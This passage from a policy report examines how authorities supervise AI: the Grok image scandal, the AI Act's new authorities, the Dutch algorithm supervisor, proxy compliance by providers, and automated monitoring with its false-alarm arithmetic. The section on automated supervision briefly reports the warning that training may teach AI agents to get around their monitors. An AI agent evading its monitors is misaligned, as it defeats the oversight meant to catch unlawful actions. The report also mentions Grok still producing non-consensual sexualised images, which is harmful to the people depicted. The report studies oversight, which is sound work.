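On 9 January, X limited image generation on the network to paying subscribers. On 14 January, it said that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes. Reuters reporters who tested Grok later that month could still obtain sexualised pictures of people, even when they told it that those people had not consented, so the restrictions may have reduced the harm but did not end it. The EU's specific ban on such tools applies only from 2 December 2026, about eleven months after the scandal began.

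### What might have happened otherwise

Nobody knows what would have happened in these cases if the supervisors had had different powers. Cruise stopped its driverless cars in other states two days after the Californian order, although the DMV had no authority there, so it might have withdrawn them in California without an order. X faced public anger, blocked access in two countries and several investigations at the same time, and no one can separate their effects. OpenAI might have improved its privacy notices even if it had not lost its Italian users for four weeks.

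The cases also can't show whether a stricter check before launch would have been better. It might have prevented the harm or delayed the service without finding anything. All three companies were famous, which makes a quick response more likely than it would be for an obscure hiring system. Researchers could learn more by following similar systems in places where supervisors have different powers.

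The evidence supports a narrower conclusion, that a broadly worded power can deal with a fault its drafters did not foresee, and that an authority can use it within days or weeks. This is an advantage over writing a new law, though its size is unknown.

### New authorities under the AI Act

The AI Office's powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026, so it is too early to judge them by results. The Garante took 19 months to go from its urgent order to a fine. At that pace, a case that the AI Office opened on the day its powers took effect would end in March 2028. Fines would also be an incomplete measure, because an evaluation that persuades a provider to repair a model may do more good than a fine and leave little public record.

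National authorities face a more basic problem, because a member state can name its supervisors before it settles their powers. Member states had to name their supervisors under the AI Act by August 2025. Italy named its main authorities in a law of September 2025, but the decree on national authorities' powers was still a draft in July 2026, when the data protection authority gave its opinion on it (Garante Privacy's *Parere su uno schema di decreto legislativo di adeguamento della normativa interna* (2026)). Italy is one of 27 member states, and others may be further ahead.

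A shortage of staff and skills is likely to be a longer-lasting obstacle than missing decrees. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that supervising AI agents takes deep technical expertise and costly investment, which governments are struggling to provide. They add that dividing the work between national authorities and the AI Office could delay action when an agent causes trouble.

Even asking for information takes expertise. Stein and colleagues describe it as a repeated process in which officials choose a figure that might be informative, request it, analyse it and use the result to decide what to ask next. They suggest Britain's statistics office, which can legally compel businesses to answer its surveys, as a model for AI. But an authority with that power and no analysts would be unable to interpret the figures it collected.

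### Inside the new Dutch supervisor

After the childcare benefits scandal, the Dutch government gave its data protection authority the job of coordinating the supervision of algorithms. Segeren and colleagues studied the authority's new department while it was being set up, using social security as their test case. They read policy documents and interviewed experts to learn each organisation's aims and powers, then applied their safety engineering technique to the two national agencies that pay benefits and police their misuse.

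They found that the new supervisor had no formal powers of its own at the time and had to rely on informal contacts and the powers of other supervisors. Supervisors in general had limited means and did not know enough about the role of algorithms in the benefits system. The government had created a public register of algorithms, but the law did not require public bodies to use it, so supervisors could not count on having a full list of the algorithms they were meant to supervise.

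The safety analysis identified three main ways the use of algorithms can lead to harm. First, an algorithm may use faulty logic, for instance when it selects people for investigation. Second, it may use faulty information. Third, people may not know that an algorithm played a part in a decision, which makes the decision harder to contest.

The second route is particularly difficult for a supervisor who inspects one organisation at a time. Dutch agencies, for example, exchange data automatically through a shared network. If one agency counts holiday pay as income in the month an employer pays it, and another spreads it over the year, the second agency could misread the first's figure and cut someone's benefit by mistake, even though each agency's software worked as intended. To find that fault, an inspector would have to follow the data from one agency to the other.

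Segeren and colleagues also found that the agencies faced conflicting demands. They had to be efficient yet treat each case with care, and serve citizens while looking for fraud. Political pressure favoured efficiency and fraud control in the early 2010s, shifted towards care after the scandal, and has recently started to shift back. Ministers may therefore have told an organisation to do the opposite of what its supervisor advises.

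The study describes how harm could happen, but does not measure how often it happens or whether the supervisor prevents any of it. Its first author was an intern at the authority during the research and now works there, which gave the team unusual access but also a reason to favour a stronger supervisor. The most relevant finding here is that the supervisor lacked formal powers, which others can easily check. The Netherlands had created the authority before giving it those powers.

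### Receiving documents and checking them

The video that the DMV received from Cruise the day after the accident was misleading because it stopped too early. Supervisors who rely on companies' documents also risk being misled. In *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) use an economic model to explain why a company may supply every required document and still do too little about the harm. They call this proxy compliance.

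In their model, a provider decides how open to make its system to inspection and how much effort to put into safety. More openness costs money and makes a penalty more likely, so the provider offers only the minimum that customers or the law require. The deployer then decides how closely to monitor the system. If switching to another provider would be expensive, evidence of a fault gives the deployer little leverage, so it monitors less. The regulator can punish only what someone can prove, so the provider has less reason to make the system safe.

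In their numerical example, the probability of harm is 60% if the provider makes no effort, and each unit of effort reduces it by the same amount. The provider's best choice is

effort = H + D, up to a maximum of 0.60

where H is the pressure from the required openness and the deployer's monitoring, and D is the pressure from independent audits. With the required openness alone, H is about 0.18, which leaves a 42% probability of harm. Burnat and Davidson compare three arrangements.

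| Arrangement | Provider's effort | Remaining probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Switching is expensive, no independent audit | 0.23 | 37% |
| Switching is cheap, no independent audit | 0.33 | 27% |
| Switching is cheap, strong independent audit | 0.60 | 0% |

The last row combines both reforms, but the audit alone would produce the same result. Any D above about 0.42 brings effort to 0.60, however expensive it is to switch. Cheaper switching helps only when audits are weak.

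The numbers are invented, and the model leaves out unforeseen risks because it assumes everyone knows how dangerous the system is. It is useful mainly for distinguishing a duty to write more documents, which leaves the provider in control of the evidence, from a right to test the system independently, which does not. Under the AI Act, much of what providers of high-risk systems must do is documentation, while the AI Office can evaluate AI models itself.

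British experience suggests that risk assessments are often poor. Reed and colleagues report that when Ofcom reviewed online services' first year of assessments, many services had left out important information about governance and had not clearly identified who was responsible for the assessment. Officials can spot such gaps by reading an assessment, but it is much harder to tell from a complete and well-written one whether the safeguards work.

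Companies may also avoid learning about faults. Reed and colleagues point out that careful monitoring produces evidence that a regulator can later use against the company, whereas a company that monitors little can plead ignorance. Microsoft funded their research, but the incentive they describe supports more supervision as well as leniency. Britain's data protection regulator partly offsets this incentive by considering whether a company reported its own breach. Such leniency works only if the regulator has a good chance of discovering the breach anyway, since otherwise the company is still better off staying silent.

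### Shared experts, outside auditors and automated supervision

Few authorities can afford a full team of AI specialists, so several could share one. Four British regulators already coordinate their work on digital services through a joint forum. A shared team could test a hiring system for one authority and a credit model for another, and would notice if both had the same fault. But like the Dutch coordinator, it would depend on its members to act on what it found, and a fault that fell between two members' fields might still be no one's responsibility.

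Outside auditors can add capacity faster. But Burnat and Davidson warn that audits can become a formality, because the auditor and the company both benefit from looking rigorous. Stein and colleagues caution that industry-funded monitoring can be of low quality without the right incentives. The authority could choose the auditor, charge the provider a fee and publish the results. This would remove the most obvious conflict of interest, but the auditor would still need the legal right to test the system. Burnat and Davidson note that several large online platforms, including X, restrict technical access in ways that prevent outsiders from checking the platforms' claims.

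Automated supervision, in which software monitors other software, is the most ambitious remedy. Reed and colleagues explain that it is an appealing way to supervise AI agents because their actions are hard to predict or reproduce, so investigating one breach afterwards reveals little about the next. The company or even the regulator could instead monitor actions as they happen and block forbidden ones. But Reed and colleagues warn that training may teach agents to get around the monitor, and that different monitors may share the same mistakes.

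False alarms are a more ordinary problem. Suppose agents at a large bank make a million decisions a day, of which ten are unlawful. A monitor catches nine of the ten but also wrongly flags one in every thousand lawful decisions. It will raise about 1,009 alarms a day, 1,000 of them false. A team that can examine 100 alarms a day, chosen at random, will find about one unlawful decision. To find most of them, the authority would need ten times the staff or a monitor with far fewer false alarms.
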